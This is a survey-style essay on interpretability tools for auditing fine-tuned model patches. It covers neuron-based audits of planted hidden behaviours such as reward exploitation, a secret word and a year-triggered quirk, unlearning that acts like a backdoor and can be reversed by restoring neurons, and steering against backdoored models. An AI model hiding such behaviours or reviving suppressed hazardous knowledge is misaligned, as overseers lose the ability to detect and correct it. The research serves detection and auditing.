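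In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) read activations without a dictionary of features. They train one copy of the language model to describe an activation vector in words, and another to rebuild the vector from the description. AI agents using this tool outperformed baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of feature numbers, but training rewards them for helping to rebuild the vector, not for being true. Each tool also contains two full-sized language models, and a patched model might need a new pair for the same reason that it might need a new SAE.

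### Reading neurons directly

A model's own neurons come with the model, so they need no extra training, and every neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original. Researchers mostly gave up on neurons because a single one can respond to several unrelated things. In November 2026, two researchers at Anthropic argued that giving up on them was a mistake.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In their samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

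*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) treats a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. It chooses neurons by their labels, the passages that activate them and the words they promote, with no further training. Steering with these neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods. At detecting harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword searches but not classifiers trained on labelled examples. These untrained directions did better than SAE features did in AxBench, though the tests were different.

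They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining. That fits OpenAI's explanation of the misaligned personas. If the finding holds generally, a description of a neuron written before fine-tuning should still be useful afterwards, which would avoid much of the trouble with outdated SAEs.

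新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes an experiment on how much an auditor can learn about a patch this way. The researchers collected 68 LoRA patches, 58 with a hidden behaviour and ten without. The hidden behaviours included believing false facts, exploiting flaws in a reward and hinting at a secret word while refusing to say it. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three toolsets, without knowing how they had been trained.

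| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviours identified |
|---|---|
| The model's replies | 40% |
| Replies, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

One patch made the model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the model never showed the behaviour, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

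An unlabelled LoRA patch is evidently much easier to read than you would expect from its millions of numbers. More than half of the improvement came from steering along the largest changes and reading what the model wrote, without interpreting any neurons. These percentages leave out the ten clean patches, so they don't show how often the auditor saw faults that weren't there. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, although it had descriptions of the training to check them against. Each patch counted had a planted behaviour to find, whereas a company's patch might change a dozen things slightly.

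### What neurons revealed about unlearning

Shone and Dunlap also examined models (23, according to 新智元) that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. On the usual test, which asks a model to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

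The neurons helped explain how the models retained knowledge that didn't appear in their answers. Four of the unlearning methods, including simple gradient ascent, strengthen neurons that are active on all text, usually by 3 to 50 times, which seems to block the answer near the end of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test work more like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's computation.

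In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier activity was enough to make some of the right answers rank first again. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

A fix made by training can work something like a conditional feature edit, pushing the activations along a direction when a certain subject comes up. Sometimes the developers intend this, as with RMU. The log of a feature edit would record the push, but nobody can see it by looking at the finished weights of a trained model, and a low test score makes it easy to mistake for deleted knowledge.

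### Could neurons replace SAEs?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata of Goodfire, the company that made the commercial case for SAE steering in 2024, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

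Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and newer models. He also thinks that many neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of things got that way because one idea grew out of another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, similarly describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise.

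If they are right, a developer might not need an SAE to edit or diff a model. According to Africa's (2026) summary in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata also says that SAEs mostly find copies of existing neurons. That is hard to reconcile with Templeton and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Sonnet, where few of the sampled features duplicated a neuron. The difference may depend on the model, or on which part of it researchers examine.

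*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Far fewer SAE features were active per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, under 300, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the SAE covers only one layer and leaves a considerable reconstruction error.

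A list of edited neurons would be longer than the record of a feature clamp. In Shone and Dunlap's study, as 新智元 reports it, 15 of the 18 facts tested each took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. When the researchers suppressed the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. The neurons were readable, and most were related to the fact. But a neuron that promotes "John" helps the model recall many facts, so switching it off to hide a hacking tool with "John" in its name could also affect answers about the Gospels.

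Neurons look more promising for interpreting a patch than for making a tidy one. Interpretation is also the top priority of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and now concentrates on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

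### When fixes pile up

A company that applies both kinds of fix to one model has to manage how they interact. Steering a model that someone else has fine-tuned can be difficult even if it has only one fault to remove.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried steering on 16 models with backdoors. They were concerned about the thousands of open models from which users have removed the ability to refuse, because anyone who uploads such a model could also add a backdoor. A direction based on questions from Anthropic's earlier research on detecting backdoors worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage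 that steering does to written answers.

The order of feature edits can matter. Suppose one clamp raises feature 1 from 0 to 50, and another at the same layer holds feature 2 at 0. Feature 2 is just below its activation threshold, and each unit added along d₁ raises its encoder's reading by 0.1. If the code computes both clamps from the original activations, the second clamp changes nothing, and later layers receive activations in which feature 2 is at 5. If the code applies the clamps in sequence, the second clamp subtracts 5 units along d₂, which lowers feature 1 from 50 to 49.5 if the overlap is the same in the other direction. The difference is small with two edits, but a log that lists layers, features and values without the order doesn't fully specify the model.

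A less obvious dependency arises when one edit changes the condition that triggers another. For example, the hiring fix might run only when a feature for résumés is active, and a later edit might ablate that feature because it makes the model write stiff, formal letters. The hiring fix would then never run, and the bias would return even though both log entries were still correct.

Thirty edits form 435 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss effects that need three features together, like those Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen reported. The total change to the activations also grows with the number of edits. If each of thirty edits adds a vector 10% as long as the activations, and the vectors are at right angles, their sum is about 55% as long as the activations (√30 × 10%). Louapre's model broke down at a steering strength not much higher than that. Ablations should add up to a smaller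 change, because ablating a feature does nothing on tokens where it is inactive.

A company that merges several LoRA patches into a model's weights gets W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …, and it can't separate the terms again unless it has kept the patch files. With the files, it can switch off any one patch, but each later patch was trained on a model that included the earlier ones, so removing the first may leave the second correcting a fault that no longer exists. Feature edits have the same weakness if their strengths were chosen with earlier edits switched on, but they are easier to readjust because each has only one strength to change.

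Repeated patches can also obscure each other's effects. For example, OpenAI trained a model on insecure code, then repaired it by training it on health advice. Someone who examined only the final model would have to separate the effects of the two rounds, which may partly cancel out in the same features.

When Muhamed and colleagues compared a series of clamps with repeated fine-tuning, they measured what the model could still do but not how easily someone could work out what had been done to it. The audit of LoRA patches could be adapted to measure this. Researchers could make the same ten repairs to two copies of a model, using feature edits on one and successive patches on the other, and let an auditor examine both. Asking the auditor to predict how each copy will behave on untested prompts would be more informative than asking for a list of the repairs, because the first copy's log already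 lists them.
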